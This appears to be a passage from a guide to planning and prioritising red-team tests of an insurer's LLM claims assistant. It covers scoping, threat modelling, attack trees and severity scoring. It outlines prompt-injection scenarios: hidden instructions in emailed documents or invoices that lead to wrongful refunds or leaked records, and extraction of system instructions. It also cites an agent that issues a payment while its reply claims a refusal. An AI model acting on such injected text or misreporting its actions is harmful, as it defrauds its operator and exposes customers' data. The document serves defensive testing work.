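A higher level takes more time and brings more risk, so the planner should choose the lowest level that would settle the decision. An inventory of software versions might have been enough to find the outdated component in Microsoft's case. If the organisation has a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product), the institute suggests using it.

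A claim that an attack does *not* work needs separate treatment, because a list of versions can show that a known flaw may be present but not that C1 stops hostile documents.

### What the source of each component rules out

The source of a component largely determines which tests are feasible, so the institute sorts the model, plug-ins, libraries and other software into commercial services, open-source software and in-house work.

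| Source | Inside knowledge | Logs | Tests with heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Usually black-box only | What the supplier will share under its terms | Avoid |
| Open-source software the organisation runs | Black-box or white-box, including a model's parameters | Full | Possible if nobody else uses the installation |
| In-house work | Black-box or white-box | Full | Possible if nobody else uses the installation |

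Suppliers of up-to-date commercial services have often fixed known flaws already, so the institute suggests checking that the fixes work and concentrating on recent attack methods. A red team will have difficulty checking whether a commercial model leaks personal information from its training data, because that data is usually unknown. Testers can see more of how open-source software works, but its known flaws may not have been fixed. For example, a company that modified an old version may have missed later fixes.

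One product may contain several models, for example one that writes search queries, one that drafts answers and one that checks them. The planner should classify each separately. If a model is fine-tuned, the organisation's own training data also belongs on the list, because an attacker could corrupt it. The claims assistant uses one rented model without fine-tuning, so its list is short.

### Recording the configuration

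Test results apply to a particular configuration, so the team needs to write it down before the first attempt. The institute's list of information to collect includes the system instructions, the defence mechanisms, the versions and privileges of plug-ins, and the parameters the application sends to the model. For the claims assistant, the record could look like this.

| Item | What to record | Change that voids results |
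|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's exact version identifier, with the date of each attempt | Any new version |
| System instructions | The full text | Any edit |
| Retrieval contents | A dated copy of the policy texts and of any documents the testers add | A new source, or a new person or program that can add text |
| Tool permissions | Which records the assistant can open, whom it can email, its €500 refund limit and the €200 approval threshold | A new tool, or any change to a permission or limit |
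| Filter settings | C1's version, rules and blocking threshold | Any change |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control the model's random draw, such as temperature (higher values give more varied output) | Any change |

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which examines groups of AI agents working under different deployment rules, calls for certifying a deployment again after any change to its resources, model, prompt or rules. This is a stricter standard than the institute's advice to retest after changes. The paper also holds that results measured on one deployment don't carry over to another, although the procedure does. An insurer therefore can't rely on the success rates that another company measured, even if both rent the same model.

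Repeating the whole exercise after every edit would be too expensive for most companies. A workable rule is that a change voids the clean results of every test whose route passes through the changed part. A new model version voids nearly all clean results except those from tests in which a script replaces the model. A new approval threshold voids the clean results of the refund tests but not those of the email tests. The team should keep successful attacks on the list of weaknesses until a retest clears them, because a change elsewhere may have hidden the flaw without repairing it.

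The table exempts routine edits to the policy texts because staff may make them every week. This is a compromise, since an innocent edit can still change the assistant's behaviour. Customers may also start sending different kinds of documents even if the insurer changes nothing, and the institute counts such drift as another reason to retest. Setting an expiry date for all results, perhaps after six months, would limit both problems.

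The team should compare the staging and production records on the first and last day of testing. Majumdar and colleagues warn that update mechanisms can leave inconsistent versions in use. If the provider replaces the model on the fifth day, the team has tested two applications for about a week each and must report them separately.

### How a scope goes wrong

A common mistake is to test an agent as if it were a chatbot. Suppose the testers send the claims assistant 300 messages and read only the replies. One reply refuses a refund, so they record a success for the controls. But the tool log contains a payment order that the assistant issued before it wrote the refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, which covers OWASP's criteria for choosing a testing vendor, vendors who look only at model output and ignore tool calls and workflow actions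 miss the most important risks of agents. The criteria also require tests that follow an agent's stored information across sessions, which a chat-only test would probably skip.

Another mistake is to test a staging copy that lacks the real filters. If the developers left out C1 to save money, the testers will report attacks that production would have blocked, and the insurer may spend its repair budget on the wrong part. If they left out C5, the test won't show whether the defenders would notice an attack. The testers can create the same gap by asking for alerts to be suppressed during the exercise, which the Japan AI Safety Institute allows because attacks may generate a large number of log entries. Suppressing alerts is reasonable when testing the model's resistance, but it puts C5 out of scope, and the plan has to record that.

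The most serious mistake is to exclude a supplier that holds the main risk. Suppose an outside firm runs the insurer's record system, and its software enforces C2. If the firm refuses permission, the testers may work with a local copy that has invented records and no access check, which would make any result for C2 meaningless. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) includes a sample exercise with a related difficulty. The team considered seven scenarios for a company chatbot and left out one in which users read documents they had no right to see. It rated the possible harm as high but the attack as hard to carry out, because the environment did not manage access rights. The team recorded its reason, so later readers can see that the scenario should be reconsidered once the company introduces access rights.

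If the firm refuses, the insurer can ask for the firm's own red-team results, which the institute includes among the materials to collect, or offer to test on the firm's premises under supervision. If neither works, the chief operating officer should make the decision as though C2 did not exist.

### The insurer's scope

Suppose every supplier except the payment company has agreed in writing by 26 October. The record firm has offered its own test installation, with the access check switched on. The insurer's scope is then as follows.

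| Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staging copy of the assistant, with its memory and controls C1 to C6 | In scope | The decision depends on the whole route from email to refund |
| Rented model, through one named account | In scope, black-box | The provider has agreed; a sample of tests runs with C1 off |
| Copy of the policy store | In scope | An employee could plant text that the model reads |
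| Record system's test installation, with invented customers | In scope | The supplier's software enforces C2 |
| Email service, incoming and outgoing | In scope | Hostile documents arrive through it, and C4 limits what leaves |
| Staff who approve refunds and read alerts | In scope | The remaining risk depends on how soon somebody notices |
| Live assistant | In scope for a comparison of settings and a few harmless documents | The comparison shows whether staging results apply to production |
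| Payments | Simulated | The payment company has not replied |
| Garages and other outside recipients | Simulated with mailboxes the insurer owns | No outsider should receive test email |
| Data-centre administrator as attacker | Desk review | The machines and their administrators belong to the cloud host |
| Model's training data | Out of scope | The provider does not disclose it; the insurer asks for the provider's own test results |
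| Flooding with traffic, and the cloud host's shared machines | Out of scope | The authorisation forbids both |

The chief operating officer should see this table before testing starts, because the simulated and excluded items limit what the results can prove. The payment simulator matters most for the December decision. It can show that the assistant issued a wrongful payment order, but not whether the payment company's fraud checks would have stopped it. Until the company agrees to a test, the insurer should assume that the payment would have gone through.

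## Turning threats into test scenarios

Once the scope is settled, the insurer's testers decide what to try through threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that teams do this before they test any agent, listing every tool, data source, trust boundary and external input as they go. A trust boundary is a point where information passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees, such as where a stranger's email reaches the model.

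### From assets to attackers

The planner starts with what the insurer must protect. For the claims assistant, that means refund money, customers' records, the system instructions and customers' ability to rely on what the assistant tells them about their cover. Planners easily forget the last one because it isn't something an attacker can steal.

The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's parts with an arrow for each movement of information. The planner marks every place where text that an outsider may have written reaches the model. The claims assistant has four such entry points: customers' messages, the documents attached to them, the policy texts that retrieval fetches, and tool results. Tool results are the least obvious. For example, a customer's record may contain a note that the customer supplied a year ago, and the model reads it every time it opens the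 record.

The planner then marks the three places where the model's output triggers a tool: record lookup, email and payment. Pairing each of the four entrances with each tool gives twelve candidate routes, few enough to review in an afternoon. The wording of the replies needs a separate review, since bad advice can do harm even if every tool works properly.

The last step is to identify plausible attackers. The scope already lists customers, garages and the employee who can edit policy texts. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests turning such a list into personas, short descriptions of typical users. These describe attackers' skills and motives, and the harm victims could suffer. In the institute's sample exercise on a company chatbot, the attackers include dissatisfied employees about to leave and managers curious about other departments. The possible victims include new recruits who depend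 on the chatbot's document store. Such details affect the tests because a claims handler with a grudge already knows that refunds of €200 or less need no approval, while a stranger has to discover it.

### Risk scenarios and attack scenarios

The institute divides scenario writing into two stages. The first produces a risk scenario, which identifies the part of the system that causes concern, the damage that could follow and who would suffer it. The second produces an attack scenario, which describes the environment the attacker targets, the point of entry and the techniques the attacker combines. One risk scenario can have several attack scenarios.

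This division lets people who know nothing about attacks contribute. In the institute's annex, the attack planner makes the first entries, naming the weak point, the type of attack and the possible consequence. Data scientists and security staff then judge how feasible the attack is, what must already be true for it to work, and how far the damage would spread. The application's manager, business experts and the risk department add the cost to the business and the harm to users. Finally, the red team's leader decides whether to test the scenario and records the reason.

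No one person could have written the whole scenario in the institute's main example, which is about an application that runs operating-system commands written by its model. The attack planner points out that an attacker could inject their own command. The technical staff add that this could shut down or destroy the whole system, and the business side adds lost sales, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits.

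The institute traces the attack scenario through the system in three steps. Can hostile material get past the input checks, or into a source the model uses? Does the model then produce harmful output? Does that output get past any later checks and do damage? For a wrongful refund, the insurer would ask whether a hidden instruction gets past the input filter (C1), whether the model issues a payment order, and whether the payment goes through. If the attack fails, the team can see which part of the system stopped it.

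Before running any tests, the team prioritises the scenarios according to its time and budget and checks each one for ethical, legal and social problems. High-risk scenarios that the team decides not to run still belong in the report.

### Attack-defence trees

It is hard to see what a dozen attack routes have in common in a plain list. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. An attack-defence tree also shows the safeguards, each attached to the step it makes harder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents three attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and coordinates outside tools such as translators. The attacker's goals in the three trees are to interfere with medical procedures, to leak health records and to cut off access to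 them.

They had already drawn the data flows and examined each element with STRIDE, a checklist whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They had also placed the resulting threats on eight boundaries within the system. For the trees, they sorted the threats under each goal into preconditions (things that must already have gone wrong) and execution (the attack itself). Three connectors join the steps: OR means any one step is enough, AND means the attacker needs all of them, and sequential AND means the attacker needs all of them in a fixed order.

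The branch for prompt injection shows how this works. The attacker first needs control over what reaches the model, and can get it in any of five ways: stealing a user's login, infecting a user's computer, being a dishonest authorised user, stealing an access key or intercepting traffic. The attacker can then inject instructions directly or through a source such as a translator or knowledge base. Four of the five ways are ordinary computer crimes, which a team that only writes prompts would probably overlook.

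The trees also showed where one defence helps against several attacks. A hijacked session, for example, can lead to manipulated medical advice or leaked records, so protecting sessions helps against both. The OR connectors showed where a defence achieves little. When Nagaraja and Bahsi strengthened the system against one precondition for prompt injection, the whole route became only slightly harder, because an attacker could use one of the other four.

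A small tree for the insurer might look like this:

- **Goal:** the insurer pays a refund it does not owe.
  - **First**, hostile text reaches the model by any one of these routes:
    - a claimant emails a document, which C1 inspects;
    - a garage emails an invoice, which C1 inspects;
    - an employee edits a policy text, which C1 does not inspect.
  - **Then** the model orders a payment of one of these sizes:
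    - more than €200, which the human approval (C3) holds;
    - €200 or less, which goes straight through, although the alert on unusual tool use (C5) may warn somebody.

Of the six controls, only C1 can prevent the loss from a small refund, and it does nothing about the employee. The insurer is also more exposed than the healthcare assistant in the study, because anyone with an email address can send the insurer a document, while the attacker in the study has to gain a foothold before injecting anything.

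Trees have limits, some of which matter a good deal for agents. Nagaraja and Bahsi modelled a representative design rather than attacking a running system, so their trees show possible routes but not how often each one works. They rated the difficulty of each step with CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. The version they used cannot properly represent agents that call one another in endless loops, or floods of requests that run up a bill, so they used rough substitutes. Alerts and logs did not change the ratings because they do not make an attack harder. An insurer that relied on such ratings would conclude that C5 is worthless, even though the chief operating officer's decision depends on how soon somebody notices an attack.

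### Harm without an attacker

An attack tree also cannot represent a customer who asks an honest question and gets a wrong answer. People disagree about whether a red team should test for this.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide recommends considering cases in which users come across harmful information by accident, and two of the seven risk scenarios in its sample exercise need no attacker. In one, an administrator uploads a document that users should not see. In the other, garbled or mistyped input makes the output unstable. The sample team chose to test both. The institute also wants scenarios to address seven concerns: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. Each organisation decides how much each concern matters for its application, and the sample team rated fairness and high-risk use as low. This scope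 fits awkwardly with the institute's own definition of red teaming as a check from the attacker's side.

The OWASP AI Exchange sets a narrower scope for security testing, which it defines as simulated attacks. It leaves correct functioning to performance validation, in which developers compare the model's outputs with expected ones on a prepared test set. It accepts, however, that red teaming can go beyond security. Sinha and colleagues note that conventional red teams deal mainly with harm to organisations, while AI applications can also harm people directly, for instance by damaging their mental health. They advise teams that test for these harms to consult specialists such as psychologists.

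The best argument for leaving these harms out is that red teaming is poorly suited to measuring them. A red team looks for the worst answer it can provoke. To find out how often ordinary customers get wrong answers, someone needs to collect a fair sample of ordinary questions and have an expert mark the replies. Skill at attacking adds little to that work, and doing it would use up some of the insurer's ten testing days.

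The argument for including them is that nobody else may be checking. The boundary is also less clear than it looks, because a dishonest customer could coax the assistant into promising cover in writing. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a similar problem, in which a user persuades a chatbot to quote a price that might be legally binding.

The insurer should include wrong advice in its test scenarios, since the officer is deciding whether the assistant may send email without a person's approval. But claims handlers should write the questions and mark the answers, and the report should keep these error rates separate from the attack results.

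### The insurer's five scenarios

The planner can now reduce the possible harms and routes to a short list.

| Scenario | Actor | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A dishonest claimant | A hidden instruction in an emailed document | The insurer pays a refund it does not owe |
| S2 | A customer | Messages to the assistant about the customer's own claim | The customer obtains another customer's record |
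| S3 | Somebody at a repair garage | A hidden instruction in an emailed invoice | The assistant emails a customer's record to an outsider |
| S4 | A stranger preparing a fraud | Questions sent to the assistant | The assistant discloses its system instructions |
| S5 | An ordinary customer, with no attacker involved | An honest question about cover | The assistant wrongly tells the customer that the policy covers a loss |

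S1, S3 and S5 are directly relevant to the December decision about refunds and unapproved email. S2 and S3 each expose a customer's record, but the team needs both because the actors and routes differ. S2 mainly tests which records the assistant can open, and S3 tests where it can send them.

S4 may do no damage by itself, but the institute advises repairing weaknesses that reveal how a system works, because an attacker can use them to prepare further attacks. If the claims assistant's instructions mention the €200 threshold, a fraudster who reads them knows how much to ask for.

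The scenarios contain no attack text and no number of attempts. They should be short enough for a claims manager to read and dispute.

### Checking coverage against published lists

A team that writes scenarios from its own diagram may miss threats that others have already encountered, so published lists of threats are a good check. In August, OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models. It kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition but reordered eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. It also renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure", which covers any material not meant for users that an attacker can read back. The table compares the insurer's scenarios with the ten categories, listed in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

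| OWASP category, 2026 | Insurer's scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | S1, S3 |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | S2, S3 |
| 3. Excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs) | S1, S3 |
| 4. Supply chain | None |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | None; the model's training data is out of scope |
| 6. Unbounded consumption (use that exhausts the service or the budget) | None; the authorisation forbids flooding |
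| 7. Misinformation | S5 |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | S4 |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in retrieval and its data store) | S5 in part, if the assistant retrieves the wrong passage |
| 10. Improper output handling | S1 and S3 in part, since they follow the model's output into the tools |

The five scenarios omit row 9. The copy of the policy store is in scope because an employee could plant text there, but none of the scenarios has an employee as its actor. The supply-chain row is less worrying because the team can check the versions of outside components on paper.

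OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025, based on real incidents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. S1 and S3 already cover two of its categories, agent goal hijack and what Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* calls "Tool Misuse & Exploitation". Five more appear in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities raise the same question as row 4 of the table. Unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents do not apply, because the claims assistant runs no code and works alone. Memory and context poisoning and human-agent trust exploitation do apply, but no scenario follows hostile text from one session into the next, as the first would require, or has the assistant mislead the person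 who approves a large refund, as the second would.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American nonprofit MITRE, instead groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. A planner can go through these stages for each scenario and ask what the attacker would do next. For the insurer, asking how an attacker would stay in leads back to memory and the control that wipes it (C6). Teams can use the two catalogues together because OWASP has mapped its 2026 list to ATLAS.

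These lists make a poor starting point, however, because their categories describe weaknesses that many applications share and leave out what a particular owner could lose. If the insurer had begun with "prompt injection", its testers would probably have taken a stock message from a public collection and counted a success whenever the model ignored its instructions. The same test would suit a library's chatbot, and it involves neither an emailed document nor a refund. The OWASP AI Exchange does begin with a base set of known attacks, but it calls for tailoring them to anything more than a standard chatbot. In the Japanese procedure, the planner identifies weak points on the system diagram before consulting OWASP's list for possible attacks on them.

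A scenario can still be generic. In the first one in the institute's sample exercise, a malicious prompt leads to leaked confidential information, legal liability and lost trust, which could describe almost any company's chatbot. The entries beside it make it specific enough to test by naming the likely attackers and the staff whose data could leak.

The insurer can cover the three gaps by adding the planted policy text and the misled approver as further routes to the wrongful refund in S1, and the memory that carries over as another route to the record in S2. If ten days are too short for the extra tests, the plan should list the gaps as untested, because the OWASP AI Exchange counts missing coverage as a finding.

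## Ranking scenarios by severity

The insurer's testers have ten working days for five scenarios and may not have time to test the last one properly. The planner ranks the scenarios beforehand so that the least important one comes last.

The ranking relies on four ideas that people often confuse. Severity is how bad the outcome would be if the scenario happened. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within a given period. Exploitability is how easy the attack is for somebody who tries it, and it is only part of likelihood, since an easy attack may be rare if nobody profits from it. Risk combines severity with likelihood. Anyone who can type a question can try to make the claims assistant reveal its system instructions (S4), so exploitability is high, but severity is low because the disclosure does little damage by itself.

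Ranking tests before an exercise also differs from rating findings after it. The planner uses estimates to decide where to spend time. After the exercise, the team has confirmed weaknesses, and the insurer wants to know which to repair first. By then the team has measured how often each attack succeeds, so the report should not simply copy the planner's estimates. Most published scoring systems are for rating known flaws, so they are awkward for a planner who doesn't yet know whether a flaw exists.

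### Multiplying severity by likelihood

The usual tool for ranking is a severity-likelihood matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. People who understand the business score severity, and people who know the system and its attackers score likelihood. The organisation then finds the cell where a scenario's two scores meet and reads off a band, such as High, or multiplies the scores. Without written definitions, one manager will give a 4 where another gives a 2, so the insurer might start with a scale like this.

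| Score | Severity if it happens | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An inconvenience that staff put right the same day | Under 1% |
| 2 | Little direct damage, but some help to a later attack | 1–10% |
| 3 | A loss to a few customers that the insurer can make good | 10–30% |
| 4 | More than €20,000 lost before anybody stops it | 30–70% |
| 5 | Harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked customer record | Over 70% |

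The insurer's staff then score the five scenarios.

| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Wrongful refund | 4 | 4 | 16 | A fraudster can repeat refunds of €200 or less, which need no approval |
| S2 Customer obtains another's record | 5 | 2 | 10 | The access check (C2) should prevent it |
| S3 Record emailed to an outsider | 5 | 3 | 15 | Garages on the list of permitted recipients (C4) can receive anything |
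| S4 System instructions disclosed | 2 | 5 | 10 | Anybody can ask, and the text is useful mainly for later attacks |
| S5 Wrong advice about cover | 3 | 4 | 12 | Honest customers ask about cover every day |

Multiplication ranks S1 first, then S3 and S5, with S2 and S4 tied for last. The tie is suspect because it means a leaked customer record ranks the same as a leaked set of instructions.

Multiplying these scores is a mistake because they are ordinal, which means they put things in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the managers agree that each level of severity is about three times as bad as the one below. They could then number the levels 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 without changing their judgement of any scenario. The products become 243 for S3, 162 for S2, 108 for S1, 36 for S5 and 15 for S4. S2 moves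 from joint last to second only because the labels changed. With the same likelihood scores, any numbering in which each level is more than twice the one below gives this order.

The likelihood scale has a similar problem. A score of 4 means a chance of around 50% and a score of 2 means around 5%, so S1 is roughly ten times as likely as S2, but multiplying the scores makes it count as only twice as likely. The two distortions don't cancel out predictably.

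Multiplying likelihood by impact is sound when both are real quantities, such as probabilities and euros, because the product is then an expected loss. An insurer's actuaries could probably estimate losses from refund fraud this way, but they would find it much harder to estimate losses from data leaks for an assistant that has never leaked a record. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) passes the product of likelihood and impact through an exponential, risk-averse function, adjusts it for matters such as context and technical exposure, and then runs simulations to see how much the result varies. Its 29 groups of failures come from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, so the categories have a good basis. But somebody still has to supply the likelihood and impact scores, and the extra processing does not make them more accurate if they are guesses.

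### CVSS

The most widely used alternative is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The base score describes the flaw itself and leaves out the number of attackers and the system's value to its owner. It therefore measures severity, which in the security industry's sense includes exploitability, rather than risk.

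In version 3.1, the assessor answers four questions about exploitability. Can the attacker work over a network (AV, attack vector)? Does the attack need special conditions (AC, attack complexity)? What privileges must the attacker already have (PR)? Must somebody else do something, such as open a file (UI, user interaction)? Three more questions cover the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). A further setting, scope, records whether the damage crosses into a system under separate control. If it doesn't, each answer has a fixed weight and the calculation is:

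- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Base score = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

In S1, a stranger can email the hostile document, and the attack needs no special conditions, no account and no help from anyone. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, the highest possible value. If the assessor treats a false payment order as a high loss of integrity, with a weight of 0.56, impact is 3.60 and the base score is 7.5, which is High (7.0 to 8.9). Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical.

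S3 also scores 7.5, because a high loss of confidentiality has the same weight as a high loss of integrity. S2 scores 6.5 because the attacker must be a customer. The formula therefore ranks the wrongful refund above the customer record leak in S2 and level with the one in S3, although the insurer considers both leaks worse.

The result also depends heavily on single judgements. If a second assessor rates the loss of integrity from a €200 refund as low, the score for S1 falls to 5.3 and its band drops from High to Medium. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models rate real bug reports, likewise notes that one misread answer can move a flaw into another band, even though the step from answers to score is fully deterministic.

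CVSS 4.0 replaces the scope setting with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems it can reach. This suits agents better, since a manipulated assistant may do most of its damage through its tools. Many researchers still use version 3.1. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) uses it so that results can be compared with earlier work, and because version 4.0 has not become the standard in research and vulnerability databases.

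### The OWASP Risk Rating

The OWASP Risk Rating accounts for the attacker and the business, which the CVSS base score leaves out. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) lists its 15 factors, each scored up to 10. Likelihood is the average of two groups of four factors. The first group covers the attackers' skill, motivation, opportunity and numbers. The second covers how easy the weakness is to find and exploit, how well known it is, and how likely the defenders are to detect its use. Impact is the average of a technical group (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and a business group (financial damage, reputation, non-compliance and privacy). Averages below 3 are Low, those from 3 to below 6 are Medium, and higher ones are High. A small matrix then combines the likelihood and impact levels into the overall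 rating.

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

Suppose the insurer scores S3 with attacker factors averaging 5.5 and weakness factors averaging 6, which makes likelihood 5.75, or Medium. The technical impact scores are 9 for confidentiality and 1 each for integrity and availability, which average 3.7. The business factors average 7.5, so overall impact is 5.6 and S3 is rated Medium. The two 1s offset the 9, even though an accurate record and a working website do not reduce the harm to the customer whose record leaked. If the team used only the business factors, both impact and the overall rating would be High. The system's business questions are useful to a planner, but the averages need checking because they can hide a severe harm.

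Mansour Bahar and Wazan also multiply likelihood by impact to get a numerical score, which doesn't always match the matrix rating. Two of the jailbreaks they rated have the same score of 2.8, but the matrix rates one Medium and the other High. The same happens with another pair at 3.2.

### AIVSS, OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The reasoning is that the same flaw does more harm in a program that can plan, remember and use tools. The current version is 0.8, whose release on 19 March 2026 Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It has two formulas:

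- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The base must be a CVSS 4.0 score, because OWASP does not consider 3.1 scores directly comparable. The factor sum is the total for ten characteristics of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets 0.97 as the default because attacks on agents are often written in plain language that anybody can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

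For S1, the ten factors might be as follows.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | The assistant pays small refunds without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can write as well as read, within limits |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Text in a document can lead directly to a tool call |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses only the claim in hand |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its answers vary, but fixed limits apply |
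| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show what it did and only partly why |
| Persistence | 0.5 | Its memory lasts for one session |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same service account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own instructions or tools |

The factor sum is 4.5. A remote attack that needs no account and no help from a user, and seriously damages only integrity, has a CVSS 4.0 base score of 8.7. The uplift is (10 − 8.7) × 0.45 × 0.97, or 0.57, which brings the total to 9.27. With the default mitigation factor of 1.00, the final score is 9.3, which is Critical.

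If the insurer's safeguards count as partial, the score is 7.7, or High. If they count as strong, it is 6.2, or Medium. The result depends mostly on how well C1, C3 and C5 work, which the team will learn from the test. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can demonstrate effective, validated ones. This is sensible for rating a finding, but before a test it sets the mitigation factor to 1.00 for nearly every scenario. The factor also limits the severity band. A score of 10 becomes 8.3 with partial safeguards and 6.7 with strong ones, so a flaw with strong safeguards can never rate High, however bad its consequences. OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as provisional and says it will adjust it as organisations report results.

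AIVSS is also less useful for ordering scenarios than it first appears. OWASP says the uplift can significantly reshuffle findings, but in its own ten worked examples only one pair changes places, with a cascading failure moving above an impersonation. The examples' CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands from Low to Critical, while their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal, so a planner would have seven scenarios tied at the top. The scores bunch together because the formula gives the largest uplift to the lowest base scores. Scenarios with the same ten factor scores, threat multiplier and mitigation factor stay in their CVSS order. OWASP lets the factor scores vary by scenario, but most of them would be the same here because the insurer has only one assistant.

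The system works better for explaining where a risk comes from. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but an uplift of almost 5 raises the result to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the owner should restrict the agent's autonomy, memory or tools here, since repairing the technical flaw would barely reduce the risk. For the insurer, autonomy and natural language contribute most to the factor sum, and requiring approval for every refund would reduce the autonomy factor.

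### SSVC, which gives a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees instead of a score. The assessor answers a few questions in turn, and the answers lead to an action. Suppliers, who write fixes, and deployers, who install them, use different trees.

In the supplier's version that Mansour Bahar and Wazan used, the assessor asks whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, whether it gives partial or total control, and whether harm to the public would be minimal or significant. Usefulness depends on whether the attack can run automatically and how much of value it reaches. The possible decisions are to defer the repair, schedule it, do it outside the normal cycle or do it immediately. Two of the jailbreaks in their study differ only in the last two answers. The decision is immediate repair for the one with total control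 and significant public harm, and scheduled repair for the one with partial control and minimal harm.

A planner can use the same form for tests. The insurer's tree needs only two questions. Could the result change the decision on 11 December? If so, could the insurer undo the harm? S2 and S3 could change the decision and involve irreversible harm, so the team tests them first. S1 and S5 come next, and S4 waits until there is time. The chief operating officer can see at once which answer determined a scenario's rank, which is difficult with a score of 7.7. However, the tree leaves some scenarios tied. OWASP's AIVSS team is developing an SSVC method for assessing agents, to accompany its scores.

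### How well the scores separate attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether four existing rating systems can tell such attacks apart. They collected 56 published attacks, eight in each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the poisoning of training data. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated each attack under CVSS, OWASP, SSVC and DREAD. DREAD averages scores out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The researchers checked the reasoning, averaged the three ratings and measured how much each factor varied.

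Most factors varied too little to help rank the attacks. Under CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had the network as their route, and under SSVC, 53 had a published demonstration. DREAD's damage scores were nearly all 7, 8 or 9. Attack complexity was the only CVSS factor that varied a reasonable amount, and OWASP's wider scale separated attacks slightly better than CVSS did. The researchers concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models and suggested adding an attack's success rate.

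Several weaknesses in the study make this conclusion less secure. The researchers had no independent measure of harm, so they could not tell whether similar scores were wrong or the attacks were similarly harmful. Averaging three ratings also reduces variation. Although individual factors varied little, the final scores sometimes differed considerably. The eight poisoning attacks had CVSS scores ranging from 5.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical).

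The AI ratings may also be unreliable. In the researchers' check on nine known software flaws, the ratings matched the official CVSS answers for seven flaws but the full set of SSVC answers for only one. In the main study, four jailbreaks had identical CVSS answers, but three scored 7.5 and one scored 7.1, even though the formula always gives identical answers the same score. Another jailbreak is listed at 5.4, but its answers give a score of 3.7, which is in a lower severity band. *Narratives Mislead*, which includes a benchmark of 240 bug reports with vendor-confirmed CVSS answers, found that language models err in consistent directions, so averaging three models' ratings may preserve a shared error.

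The severity band can also depend on the scoring system. In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's results, seven of the eight poisoning attacks are Critical and one is High under OWASP, but only one is Critical under CVSS. Switching systems could therefore move a finding to Critical with no new evidence about the threat. Planners need to state which system a threshold such as "repair every Critical finding within a week" uses. A published rating may also not suit the planner's application. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences and classified the threats by severity and by the kind of system they affect, such as a chatbot or an agent.

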